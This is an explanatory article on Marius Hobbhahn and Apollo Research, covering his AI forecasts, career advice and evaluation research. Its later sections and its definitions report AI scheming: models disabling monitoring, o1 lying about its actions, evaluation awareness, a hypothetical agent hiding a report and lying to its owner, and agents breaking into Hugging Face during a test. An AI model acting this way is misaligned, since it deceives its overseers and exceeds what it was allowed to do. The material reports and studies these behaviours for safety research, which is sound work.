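# Marius Hobbhahn's writing on AI evaluations, timelines and safety research

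## Who Marius Hobbhahn is and what the blog contains

Marius Hobbhahn is a German machine-learning researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. He has also published his writing since at least 2021, at first on a wide range of subjects and later mostly on AI. His writing on AI includes forecasts of progress, arguments about how to test models, lists of open research problems, and advice for people who want to work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm. Some pieces give his own opinions and others report a team's work. Many contain dated predictions that readers can compare with what happened.

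### From Tübingen to Apollo Research

Hobbhahn grew up in Nuremberg, according to *Can we make AI safe?*, a profile published in Prospect in autumn 2023. The CV on his personal site lists two bachelor's degrees from the University of Tübingen, in cognitive science and computer science, then a master's in machine learning (2018 to 2020) and a PhD with Philipp Hennig that began in 2020. The PhD was about making Bayesian machine learning fast enough to use at scale. A Bayesian model keeps a spread of probabilities over its possible settings instead of a single best one, so each prediction comes with a measure of how uncertain it is. The exact calculation takes far too much computation for a large neural network, so researchers look for approximations that need less. This work was not AI safety research, but it was good training for the forecasts he later published. He also debated at university,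 and was best speaker and a grand finalist at the German national championships in 2020.

Hobbhahn turned to AI safety during his PhD. In 2022 he did independent research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. At MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, he worked on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because doing so serves some other goal it has. His mentor there was Evan Hubinger, who had helped introduce the term. From June 2022 to April 2023, Hobbhahn was a part-time research fellow at Epoch, which studies trends in AI.

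The best-known paper on the CV belongs to this second line of work. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla, Hobbhahn and four others, estimated the computation used to train 123 milestone machine-learning systems. The amount doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, in step with improvements in computer chips, and about every six months after that. The researchers also saw a separate group of very large models from late 2015 onward, mostly from companies, that took 10 to 100 times as much computation as the others.

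Apollo Research followed in May 2023, based in London with a team of eight. In its founding announcement, it argued that in many AI catastrophes, a model would at some point appear aligned with its developers' wishes while hiding from them that it was not. If so, a good way to detect deception would let researchers check whether their attempts to align a model had worked, help AI companies learn about their models before release, and give lawmakers concrete failures to examine. The team split its work between behavioural tests and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Hobbhahn told Prospect that the name refers mainly to the Greek god, who is associated with truth and light, and that interpretability brings light into the black box.

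In that announcement, the founders said they expected sufficiently capable models to fool every purely behavioural test, so evaluators would need some access to a model's internals. They also promised that if their own tools turned out to be too weak for dangerous models, they would say so publicly and argue against developing such models. They saw the value of their approach as letting humanity catch alignment failures and try again, instead of having to solve alignment on the first try. They did not think it could make advanced AI safe on its own.

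Money was short. The team put its first-year gap at $1.4 million, and Rethink Priorities, an established charity, acted as fiscal sponsor, which means that it gave the new group a legal and financial home. The founders left open whether Apollo would stay a non-profit. They thought that paid auditing might fit the mission but were wary of the incentives, and wrote that in an ideal world philanthropic or public money would cover everything. (In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced its change into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.)

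After a year, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, had a contract to build deception tests with Britain's AI Safety Institute, and had produced a demonstration for the 2023 AI Safety Summit that language models under pressure can strategically deceive their own users. The report also lists mistakes. The team had kept its interpretability work private for six months for fear of speeding up AI progress, and the lack of feedback did more harm than it had expected. It had also tried to show the whole path by which training could make a model deceptively aligned, but the project was far too large and the team cut it to one small part. Demand for the tests still grew. The biography in Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists seven system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models) that include Apollo's evaluations,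 from OpenAI's o1 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### The basic terms

An *evaluation*, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A *capability evaluation* measures what the model can do at its best. For example, a tester might give a model a program with a known bug and the tools a programmer would have, then count how often it fixes the bug in a hundred attempts. *Elicitation* is the use of prompting, tools or extra training to bring out a model's full ability. If elicitation was poor, a low score is little evidence that the model is weak, because better elicitation might have raised it.

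A *propensity evaluation* measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Suppose the tester gives the model the same bug but leaves a file with the expected answers within its reach, without mentioning it. The tester then counts how often the model copies the answers instead of repairing the program. The result can be misleading if the model can tell a test from real use, because it may behave well only during the test. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*, and it can also distort capability evaluations if the model has a reason to do badly on purpose.

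A model is *scheming* when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) gives nearly the same definition and stresses that the model deceives people knowingly. For example, an AI agent that runs a shop's advertising might come to pursue clicks for their own sake, switch off the weekly report that would show the clicks bring no sales, and tell the owner that the report has crashed. The agent would not be scheming if the report really had crashed or if it had merely misread the report. *Deceptive alignment* is an older, narrower term for when a model acts as its developers wish, possibly for a long time, only because this serves a different goal of its own.

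Scheming is hard to test for in one go, so in 2023 the founders of Apollo Research proposed testing for its components: whether a model has goals, whether it can work out which steps would serve them, and whether it knows that it is an AI model in a particular situation. They compared this to showing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. The plan was partly a reply to critics who feared that evaluators might themselves create a dangerous model or publish instructions for making one. Results from these tests support a conclusion about scheming only if the tests cover the right components.

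One suspected source of scheming is *outcome-based reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for the result it reaches, regardless of the steps it took. A dishonest route that reaches the result as well as an honest one earns the same reward. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Embedded evaluation* is testing by outsiders who have lasting, deep access inside an AI company, rather than a short look at a finished model.

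Readers need only two more terms for the forecasting posts. *Timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and *transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who fully agree about the technology can still give different timelines because they have different levels of ability in mind.

### Where the texts appear and whose views they give

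Hobbhahn's writing appears in four places. His 2021 and 2022 posts on his personal site cover many subjects, including AI, sleep, productivity, gene editing, housing policy and nuclear power. He publishes his arguments about AI on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI safety. His profile there shows twenty posts from January 2025 to October 2026, all about AI or Apollo's work, and refers readers to his personal site for a biography. He also says there that he follows Crocker's Rules, which means people may criticise him without the usual politeness. Apollo's founding announcement and some earlier group posts appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Apollo's site has company news, policies and joint research.

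Hobbhahn (2022) reported that blogging had benefited him sooner than he expected. He said that strangers sent useful feedback, that he would not have had some of his most important opportunities without the blog, and that five hours of focused work were enough to write a valuable post. He wrote many of the posts as quick public drafts of his opinions, not as finished research, which matters when judging their errors.

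The byline is the first clue to whether a post gives Hobbhahn's own opinions or Apollo's. The LessWrong list shows his name beside ten of its twenty posts, and these appear to be the ones he signed alone. They include *Catastrophe through Chaos* and *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, while experimental reports such as *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations* are joint work. But the byline can mislead, since two of the ten link to Apollo's site and one of those, *Apollo Update May 2026*, is company news. Conversely, the post about the Senate testimony is on Apollo's site, but Hobbhahn signed it and wrote it in the first person singular. The pronoun is therefore also useful. Where a text uses "we", it is safer to assume it gives a team's views, and Apollo Research counts a beginner's guide to evaluations and an essay calling for a "science of evals"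 among the team's work.

Hobbhahn is Apollo's chief executive, so he can have a stake in the opinions he publishes as his own. Apollo evaluates models for the companies that build them, and according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks those companies to pay a market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. These rules protect individual test results, but they can do little to stop Apollo's business interests from influencing its chief executive's general views on what the world needs. *The case for AGI safety products*, a post under Hobbhahn's name alone, came out on 21 January 2026, one day after Apollo announced its own product team. The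 post's argument may still be good, but the timing is relevant when judging it.

### How Hobbhahn reasons

On his CV page, Hobbhahn recommends a series on "opinions I changed" as the best introduction to how he thinks. The April 2021 instalment covers method in the most detail. It describes an idea he took from his PhD supervisor's lecture on the design of experiments, which is to ask the question whose answer will tell you the most. Information theory measures this in bits. A yes-or-no question with even odds carries one bit of information, while one whose answer you could already guess with 99% confidence carries about 0.08 bits. A pollster should therefore survey the group of voters about whom the least is known. In a disagreement, Hobbhahn tries to find out what the other person believes, exactly where they disagree, and whether the other view is more plausible than his own. He added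 that the information must also be relevant, since otherwise one would memorise the phone book. He admitted that he had no numerical model for any of this, so the idea remains a rule of thumb.

He also makes rough estimates of anything he can quantify, with a best and a worst case where he is unsure. One example in the 2021 post compares plastic bags with air travel. A kilogram of plastic causes about 6 kg of greenhouse emissions and makes around 180 bags. A return flight from Berlin to Mallorca causes 609 kg of emissions, as much as 101.5 kg of plastic, or 18,270 bags. The conclusion would hold even if the inputs were off by a factor of two. The method is useful because it quickly shows which differences are too large for such errors to matter.

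Hobbhahn's third habit is the riskiest. When an argument conflicts with his intuition, he first looks for a good defence of the intuition, and if he finds none, he acts on the argument. In his main example, he failed to do this. In January 2020 he understood the mathematics of epidemics and had read the news from China, yet he did not change his plans or even buy masks. Another example is AI safety. He wrote that he had "brushed aside" the topic when he first heard about it, but had since come to think it was humanity's most important problem.

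Hobbhahn picked examples in which the argument had won, so they all support the same conclusion, but his own series also contains a counterexample. In 2021 he firmly supported nuclear power. He judged modern reactors almost free of risk and thought renewables lacked the capacity and stability to replace coal and gas. He would even have accepted a Fukushima-sized accident every 20 years, given how many people coal smoke kills. A year later, after studying the subject further, he still thought nuclear power was safe and nearly always better than fossil fuels, but he now found it very expensive. Solar panels and batteries seemed to be cheaper already and still falling in price. His 2021 argument had left out cost. Following an argument to its conclusion does not make up for an overlooked premise, and a forecast about AI can fail in the same way.

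The two posts also disagree about how his interest in AI safety began. In the 2021 post, he had brushed it aside. In 2022 he recalled hearing of it in 2016 and immediately thinking it was important and deserved his career. Perhaps he was impressed and did nothing about it, as with the epidemic. Neither post settles this, though the 2021 version was written closer to the event. His view in 2022 is clearer. He called AI a "biased coin flip" that could help to end diseases or do terrible damage, and he wanted to spend his working life shifting the odds. He did not say which way the coin was biased, or by how much. His first numerical forecasts about AI came later that year.

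## 2022 to 2023: first forecasts and advice to newcomers and founders

Hobbhahn's forecasts began as corrections to Ajeya Cotra's. In 2020 Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report on when transformative AI might arrive, and it became the standard reference on the subject. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, summarized its result as roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. Hobbhahn used her method but thought 2050 was much too late.

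### Forecasting from biological anchors

Cotra's method depends on how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Nobody knows that amount, so she took several guesses from biology and called them anchors. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest is the computation all animal brains have performed over the history of evolution. For another anchor, she used the size of the genome to guess how many adjustable settings the AI would need. For the anchors she weighted most heavily, she assumed a neural network that computes about as fast as a brain and estimated how much training it would need on tasks lasting from seconds to years. She then combined the weighted anchors into one range of estimates.

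The other half of the method estimates when someone could afford that much computation. Chips get cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Multiplying these three growth rates gives the yearly growth in "effective" computation. For example, GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose a transformative AI needs 10³⁵, or 10¹² times as many. If effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap closes in 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, which gives 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold, the gap closes in under 12 years. Cotra had expected about 3.6, and figures from Epoch later showed 10.7, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review of the report on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

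The resulting date is only when it would become possible to train such a system. Hobbhahn guessed that it would take up to four more years for someone to build it and for its economic effects to be felt.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn changed as few inputs to Cotra's model as he could. One large change was to the computing speed the AI would need. Cotra's middle guess was about ten times the speed of a brain, while Hobbhahn thought a third of a brain's speed might be enough. He suspected that brains are bigger than a machine with more data would need to be, because people learn from little data and cannot learn in many parallel copies. He admitted that brains also have to save energy, so they may already be very efficient.

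He also thought Cotra had underestimated progress in software, and that correcting for this would bring the date forward. Her estimate of progress in algorithms came mainly from image recognition, and progress on transformers, the design behind today's language models, looked faster. She had also left out the specialised chips, compilers and code libraries that help programs use hardware well, and AI's contributions to AI research, such as finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

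His cuts to two of the anchors also make his forecast earlier. He reduced the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolution searches far less efficiently than the usual way of training neural networks, and engineers can build in knowledge that evolution had to discover. He cut the genome anchor from 10% to 1% because he saw no good way to convert bytes of DNA into settings of a network. He also thought Cotra had been too quick to rule out amounts of computation close to those already in use, since a GPT-5 might conceivably be transformative. Finally, he favored an earlier date because AI kept surprising him and because people who worked on it full-time tended to expect transformative AI sooner. Their view is weak evidence, because people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

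On the other hand, he expected progress in chips to slow down, and he thought that regulation, wars, pandemics and financial crises, none of which are in the model, could cause some delay.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's adapted model | His aggressive version | His personal view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithms to double in efficiency | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
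| Time for hardware progress to double computation | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| AI's computing speed relative to a brain's | 10 times | about 0.3 times | 0.1 times | about 0.6 times |
| Median date | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 | about 2041 |

Hobbhahn's personal estimate was later than his model's because he adjusted it by hand for things the model left out. With so many adjustable inputs, a forecaster could easily start from a favourite date and work backwards. Hobbhahn wrote that he had collected his disagreements before he saw how they would affect his forecast, and the chip forecast, which made his timelines longer, is some evidence of that. He later withdrew that correction because he had measured chips at 32-bit precision, while AI training had moved to shorter number formats and to circuits built for them. Measured with those formats and circuits, chips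 were improving faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Hobbhahn adjusted Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress in the right direction, but not by enough. Cotra's main source had found that efficiency doubled about every 16 months, but she assumed a lower rate because she expected slower progress on harder tasks. Hobbhahn's figure is close to the source's. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, algorithms for frontier AI became about three times as efficient each year, doubling every seven or eight months, which is faster than even his aggressive version assumed. The review also credits him with noticing that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for growth rates that are uncertain and change over time. He did have two more years of data than Cotra.

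By December 2023 his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, was 2030 or earlier. Part of the shift from 2041 comes from switching the target to AGI, and he said he was now confused about when the economic transformation would follow. He also put substantial probability on an AI that could automate most current jobs before 2026, and no such AI arrived. He thought the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, with whom he had discussed these models, had consistently better intuitions than he did. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

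### A story about the decades to 2050

Hobbhahn found it hard to imagine what a median of 2036 would mean for daily life, so he wrote a story about it. *The next decades might be wild* (2022) assumes that the computation for transformative AI becomes available around that year. In the 2020s, companies develop powerful but narrow systems. In the 2030s, these spread through the economy, robots take over manual trades, and failures get stranger, as when an assistant model recruits lonely people who live near its data centre to steal a copy of it. In 2040, world output grows by 10% in a year for the first time. After 2050, AIs outnumber people, who no longer really run things, and the AIs' goals determine whether that world is good or terrible.

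He had little confidence in the details but thought the exercise was useful because it made him take one capability at a time and ask how people, companies and governments would react to it. In April 2023 he added a note that the story was already too slow. He now expected much of what he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030, and in his median world an AI would in effect be running a company like Google.

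The part set before 2030 has three years left, but some of it can already be scored.

Hobbhahn expected AI to more than double a programmer's output by the end of the decade, and this looks likely to happen sooner. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. If people did the other 54% at their usual speed, they would get through about 1.85 times as much work. This rough figure leaves out the time people spend checking the agents' work, which would lower it, and the help they get on tasks the agents cannot finish, which would raise it. In the story, the quality of code also falls as its quantity explodes. David Manheim objected in the comments that most human code is mediocre because programmers' time is expensive, and that automated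 tools would write tighter code and test it better. Hobbhahn replied that he had not thought of this and found it plausible.

Hobbhahn was too cautious about adoption. In his story, the 2020s brought use by people who follow AI, "but not global mass adoption". More than a billion people already use AI. Fortune (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. The story was not quite consistent about adoption, since AI assistants in it were also as normal by 2030 as Google was in 2022.

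Hobbhahn expected trucks to drive themselves on highways while the first and last miles stayed unsolved. So far, passenger cars have gone the other way, driving themselves on city streets first, though trucks may still turn out differently. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reported that Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week in cities. But California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country.

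AI-aided hacking came early, but one major case looked different from Hobbhahn's story, in which criminals used coding models to attack hospitals and banks with outdated defences. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any criminal telling them to. The evaluator METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

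His forecast of a couple of thousand full-time alignment researchers is still unresolved. In 2023 he put the number at 100 to 500. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports an average of 63 AI-related openings a month on its job board in 2023 and 105 in 2024, with a record in January 2025. The field is clearly growing, but these jobs include policy and other work, so the counts don't measure how many people do alignment research.

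### Talking to academics and working alone

For the field to grow that much, it would need to win people over, and Hobbhahn had been trying to do so. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations he had during his master's and PhD, mostly with PhD students. He gave talks, and he and a colleague took a poster titled "AI safety introduction - questions welcome" to a European doctoral symposium.

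He found people more open than he expected, provided that he did not begin with human extinction. It worked better to start with a technical problem, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a neural network. Academics took papers seriously and tended to ignore blog posts. They also needed publications to stay in academia, so it helped to show them a path from their own work to a safety problem. For example, he would suggest that someone who trained AI systems with rewards study how to design those rewards. Pressuring people made him sound like a Jehovah's Witness, so he stopped trying to convert them and began explaining why some researchers were worried. Even those who agreed with him rarely changed what they worked on.

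One commenter warned that leaving out extinction would give people the wrong idea of the field. Hobbhahn answered that many of his conversations did reach the subject, but only after half an hour. He also pointed out that he had become more senior and AI had become more impressive, so his evidence cannot show how much the new approach helped. Others have since described the same problem. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared academics' old distrust of the field to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The article also reports that safety research is now gaining traction as the idea of transformative AI becomes more mainstream, so a newcomer today probably has less need to avoid talking about extinction.

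Hobbhahn wrote *Some advice on independent research* (2022) after about a year of doing such research alongside his PhD, just before he took six months off to do it full-time. He argued that anyone good enough to set a research agenda and carry it out alone could probably get a job at an existing organisation, and that anyone not yet that good would probably produce weak research alone. He still thought independent research suited some people, including those with a side project, those whose agenda no organisation shares, and those waiting for a job to open up. He also advised readers to decide whether they wanted to produce new research or build their skills, since many who asked him for advice actually wanted to build their skills.

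He described how such projects usually disappoint. A researcher wins a grant, runs into obstacles, narrows the question twice, and publishes something unfinished as the money runs out. To avoid this, he recommended writing a two- or three-page plan and showing it to someone senior before starting, finding collaborators, and committing to publish the result even if nothing worked. He also thought joining a training programme was almost always better than working alone.

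In a later comment on the EA Forum, Hobbhahn compared AI Safety Camp, which is part-time and online, with MATS, which is full-time and in person. He had attended both and got more out of MATS, but he guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. If so, the camp would need to do only a fiftieth as much good to be as cost-effective. He had not researched the costs, but even if his guess were several times too high, the camp would still look like good value.

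### The case for new organisations

By September 2023 he was running Apollo and turning away people he would have liked to hire. He called *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) "certainly biased" for that reason. In it he estimated that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure covers people who could contribute within a month, and the high figure those who could do so within half a year with good mentoring. He based both on his own hiring round and on the people he had seen other organisations reject.

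His argument about scale was more speculative. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo programme about 400,000. He argued that if alignment is as hard as those projects, a field of 100 to 500 people has to grow about a thousandfold. He thought transformative AI might come by 2033 and wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, so that most of the growth came early and people had time to gain experience. He doubted that existing organisations could manage this. He also thought little would be lost if new attempts failed, since most of the people involved would otherwise not be working on safety. The comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because both projects had to build enormous physical things and nobody knows whether alignment research would benefit from that many people.

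Some readers thought good research agendas or mentors were scarcer than organisations. Hobbhahn answered that people learn to lead research by doing it, and that a new group can spend its first year repeating and extending other people's work. He also responded to the claim that a few exceptional people do most of the valuable research. He said that nobody can reliably pick them out in advance, and that the same argument would justify stopping growth at any size.

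In the EA Forum discussion of the post, Ben West raised a harder objection. Most people who could found an organisation could also be managers in an existing one, and West thought they would probably do more good there. Hobbhahn replied that this depends on how much managing they would get to do, whether their agenda fits any existing organisation, and how fast the field has to grow. He said that at the current pace of hiring, nobody could build a team as quickly inside an existing organisation as in a new one. West pointed out that large companies usually grow by about the same percentage as small ones, and so add more people. Hobbhahn did not answer this. Apollo's quick early growth does not settle the question, since a small team can double by hiring a few people. Hobbhahn's point about new agendas is stronger, because someone whose idea no employer wants cannot pursue it as an employee.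 He agreed that founding is the wrong choice for most people.

Money was a further obstacle, partly because there were few people to judge proposals. Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer a "starter package" of perhaps $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months. Cotra replied that she was by then the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research. She also set a higher bar for new organisations, because inexperienced founders often run into complications.

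Founders now have more help than when Hobbhahn asked for a standard guide to starting an organisation. A list of resources for founders appeared on LessWrong in April 2026, and the forum discussion *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI* mentions Catalyze Impact, which helps new safety research organisations get started. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of vacancies, found that leadership jobs most often require management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and that research skills matter little for them. This conflicts with his hope that groups of fairly junior researchers could grow into organisations, as they would probably need to bring in a manager early. He returned to founders and funders with new proposals in 2026.

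### Applying for jobs

Two months later, *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023) addressed applicants who were being rejected. It draws on Hobbhahn's own job search and his hiring work. In late summer 2022 he applied to five or six organisations, giving himself a 5 to 20% chance at each and about 50% overall. He reached several final rounds but got no offers. In 2023 he ran 70 to 100 interviews for Apollo.

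His main advice was to get good at the work and produce evidence of it that others can check. If two applicants have similar degrees but one has spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code, the employer knows far more about that one. He thought this helped applicants more than networking or practising interview puzzles. He also recommended applying before feeling ready, being honest about one's limits, and having a plan in case every application failed, which had made his own rejections easier to bear.

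Hobbhahn called the hiring process mostly meritocratic, partly because he thought the people who had beaten him were better suited to the jobs. This evidence is limited, because an interviewer never finds out how the rejected candidates would have done. He had originally written that rejection without an interview means "You clearly aren't there yet". Neel Nanda, who selects applicants for MATS, objected that CVs are a very noisy guide and that he learned far more from a ten-hour work task, and Hobbhahn corrected the post. People from other fields may also face prejudice. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, someone with over 20 years in public health wrote that several people had described former government employees as too rigid for AI work.

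Competition was fierce in 2023, and applying widely still makes sense. So does showing one's work, though the kind of work may have to change. The designer who wrote *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) followed much the same advice by volunteering for two safety groups and rebuilding one group's website with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. When an agent can write much of the code, an employer can learn less about an applicant's engineering from a finished program than in 2023. A clear account of why the applicant chose the question and what went wrong is harder to delegate to an agent.

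## 2024 to 2026: how far evaluations can be trusted

Once Apollo Research was running, Hobbhahn and his colleagues had to ask how much their own tests could prove. AI companies had begun to promise extra safeguards, or a delay, for any model that showed dangerous abilities in tests, so a poor test could lead a company to release a dangerous model without either. Apollo's joint post *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (January 2024) argued that the evaluation field was not ready for this responsibility.

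### Why a low score proves little

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's score. The post cites research in which changing only the formatting moved some openly available models' scores by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic found that relabelling the answers from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could shift accuracy by about five points.

Scores also keep rising as people find better prompts. In late 2023 Google's Gemini Ultra set a record on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a new way of combining a model's answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 still scored higher when both models took a majority vote over 32 attempts. Days later Microsoft published a prompting method that let GPT-4 narrowly beat Google's record without any improvement to the model itself.

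When a model fails a test, it may only mean that the testers missed the right prompt, which someone else may find after release. This makes it harder for a company to show that its model is too weak to do serious harm, because the company has to estimate the most that anyone could get the model to do.

The team compared testing with aviation. Before about 1920, pilots were mainly trying to get aircraft to fly reliably. Informal standards followed, and after about 1960 regulators enforced detailed rules backed by statistics. A similarly mature science of evaluations would let researchers state exactly what a test measures, how much of the model's possible use it covers, and whether the result holds under other conditions. They might put a number on the risk, such as less than one bad outcome in 10,000 normal uses. They would also know how well results from today's models predict the behaviour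 of later ones.

To achieve this, the team wanted public funders and AI companies to pay for research on testing methods, and researchers and lawmakers to agree on basic terms early. It suggested borrowing a statistical standard from physics, where researchers sometimes require a result five standard deviations from chance. It also proposed measuring how much computation it takes to bring out a given behaviour, so that testers could state how hard they had tried.

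One commenter on LessWrong thought the post asked for too much. The commenter argued that showing a model has done something dangerous is far easier than proving it never will, and that a frightening demonstration may be enough to make governments act. The commenter also suggested that companies could restrict AI systems to conditions they can handle, as airlines do with aircraft, which is part of why aircraft are safe. Hobbhahn replied that tests are used both to demonstrate danger and to establish safety. Even if testers say they are only looking for demonstrations, he wrote, people will be reassured when a test finds nothing dangerous, especially if a release depends on the result. Companies do use results this way. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models it rated "medium" risk or below, and it released o1-preview on that basis.

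Another commenter said that modest extra training would remove much of the sensitivity to prompts. Hobbhahn was not sure. He noted that many users can prompt a model but cannot retrain it, and wanted a rule based on measurements for how much each method adds.

The proposal can also look like a reinvention of older evaluation research. The post partly answers this by crediting researchers on fairness and bias with years of work on testing and auditing, and by describing tests for dangerous abilities as the young part of the field. The older work had not solved the basic problems either. A review of 445 AI evaluations from many areas, described in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, found that papers often failed to define their concepts and claimed more than their evidence supported.

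### Forecasts instead of guarantees

Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (November 2024) warned that the need for good tests was growing faster than the supply. It described most existing safety tests as spot checks that cover only a few of the ways a model could cause harm. A small team can need months to build one good set of tests, and even a widely used set can have serious faults. SWE-bench contained 2,294 programming problems from real projects, but many turned out to be unsolvable or too vague, and skilled engineers had to check problems by hand to produce a reliable version. The work gets harder as models become more capable, because the tests have to cover more abilities. Since running tests is often only about a tenth of the total cost, Apollo asked funders to pay for building them too.

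The post said that more money, people and time could close the gap. A commenter suspected wishful thinking and asked how anyone knew that effective evaluations were possible even in principle. Hobbhahn admitted that his argument was not watertight, but he was optimistic because many of the open questions needed only simple, quick experiments. He compared the task to getting from the first transformer to GPT-3.5, which took many design choices and a lot of money but didn't require solving a deep mystery.

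Hobbhahn hoped for probabilistic forecasts, which he thought testers could produce. A forecast would give a range for what a model could do if someone put a stated amount of effort into it. Companies would agree on a threshold in advance and treat the model differently if the upper end of the range crossed it. He did not think testers could guarantee that a model would remain unable to do something whatever methods people invented later.

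Suppose a company agrees to add safeguards if an outside group could get its model to complete more than 50 of 100 difficult tasks. Evaluators spend $10,000 on elicitation, and the model completes 30. Earlier models gained about five tasks for every tenfold increase in spending, so the best guess for a group with $1 million is 40. Past forecasts had errors with a standard deviation of seven tasks. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% upper bound is 40 + 1.645 × 7, or about 51.5, which leaves a 5% chance that the true figure is higher. Because the bound is above 50, the company has to add the safeguards. If better research cut the standard deviation to five, the bound would fall to about 48.2 and the company could release the model without them.

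The forecast's reliability depends on the trend behind it. A commenter who had just done a work trial at the evaluator METR said elicitation might bring steady but diminishing gains, which testers could extrapolate. Alternatively, a new method might occasionally make a model ten times better, and a realistic forecast range would then be too wide to be useful. Nobody knew which was true, though the commenter leaned towards steady gains and thought the question could be settled with more data. Hobbhahn wanted evaluators to check how wrong their earlier forecasts had been and widen the range accordingly. He also saw evaluations as one safeguard among several.

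### Testing for scheming itself

Apollo published its best-known result on 5 December 2024, in a study Hobbhahn co-wrote. The study tested six leading models of the time, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises the result as an ability to scheme when strongly nudged. The testers gave a model a goal in its instructions and put it in a situation where deceiving its developers would serve that goal. They called this "in-context" scheming because the goal came from the prompt and not from training.

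In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk named after the paper, Meinke divided scheming into two kinds. In covert subversion, a model acts against its developers and tries to avoid being caught. In deferred subversion, it behaves well for the wrong reasons, for instance to get a chance to act later. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus disabled a monitoring system in some runs. When testers questioned OpenAI's o1 after it had begun a deception, it lied about its actions in over 85% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often o1 schemed.

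Critics objected that a model following such a prompt may only be playing a role. One researcher told Transformer that a scheming model has to act "on its own volition". José Hernández-Orallo, who studies AI evaluation, said that researchers should work out how likely the behaviour is and what causes it, not just find a prompt that produces it.

Hobbhahn and his co-authors had claimed only that models were *capable* of scheming, and the objection barely weakens that claim. Apollo Research (2024) explained that month that it had mostly been building tests for one kind of safety case, in which a developer argues that its model could not do the reasoning needed to scheme. A model that schemes while playing a role has still done that reasoning, so its developer can no longer use the argument. The objection is much stronger against anyone who cites the study as evidence that models scheme in ordinary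 use.

Apollo later accepted that its tests mixed ability and tendency in ways that were hard to separate. This difficulty arose with Claude Opus 4. Apollo had advised Anthropic against deploying an early version, and later compared it with the released one. In tests with no assigned goal and no nudge, the released model schemed half as often as the early version, though still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With a strong nudge, the two versions did not differ significantly. Training may have changed the model's tendency to scheme more than its ability. Apollo said it was still unsure whether its advice had been too cautious.

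The founders had proposed in 2023 to test the components of scheming separately, but in July 2025 Apollo Research reported that its tests of these precursor skills had been poor predictors of results in the full scheming tests. A developer therefore cannot safely treat a low score on the component tests as proof that a model will not scheme. A high score is also only weak evidence that a model will scheme, because the model may have every skill it needs but no tendency to use them.

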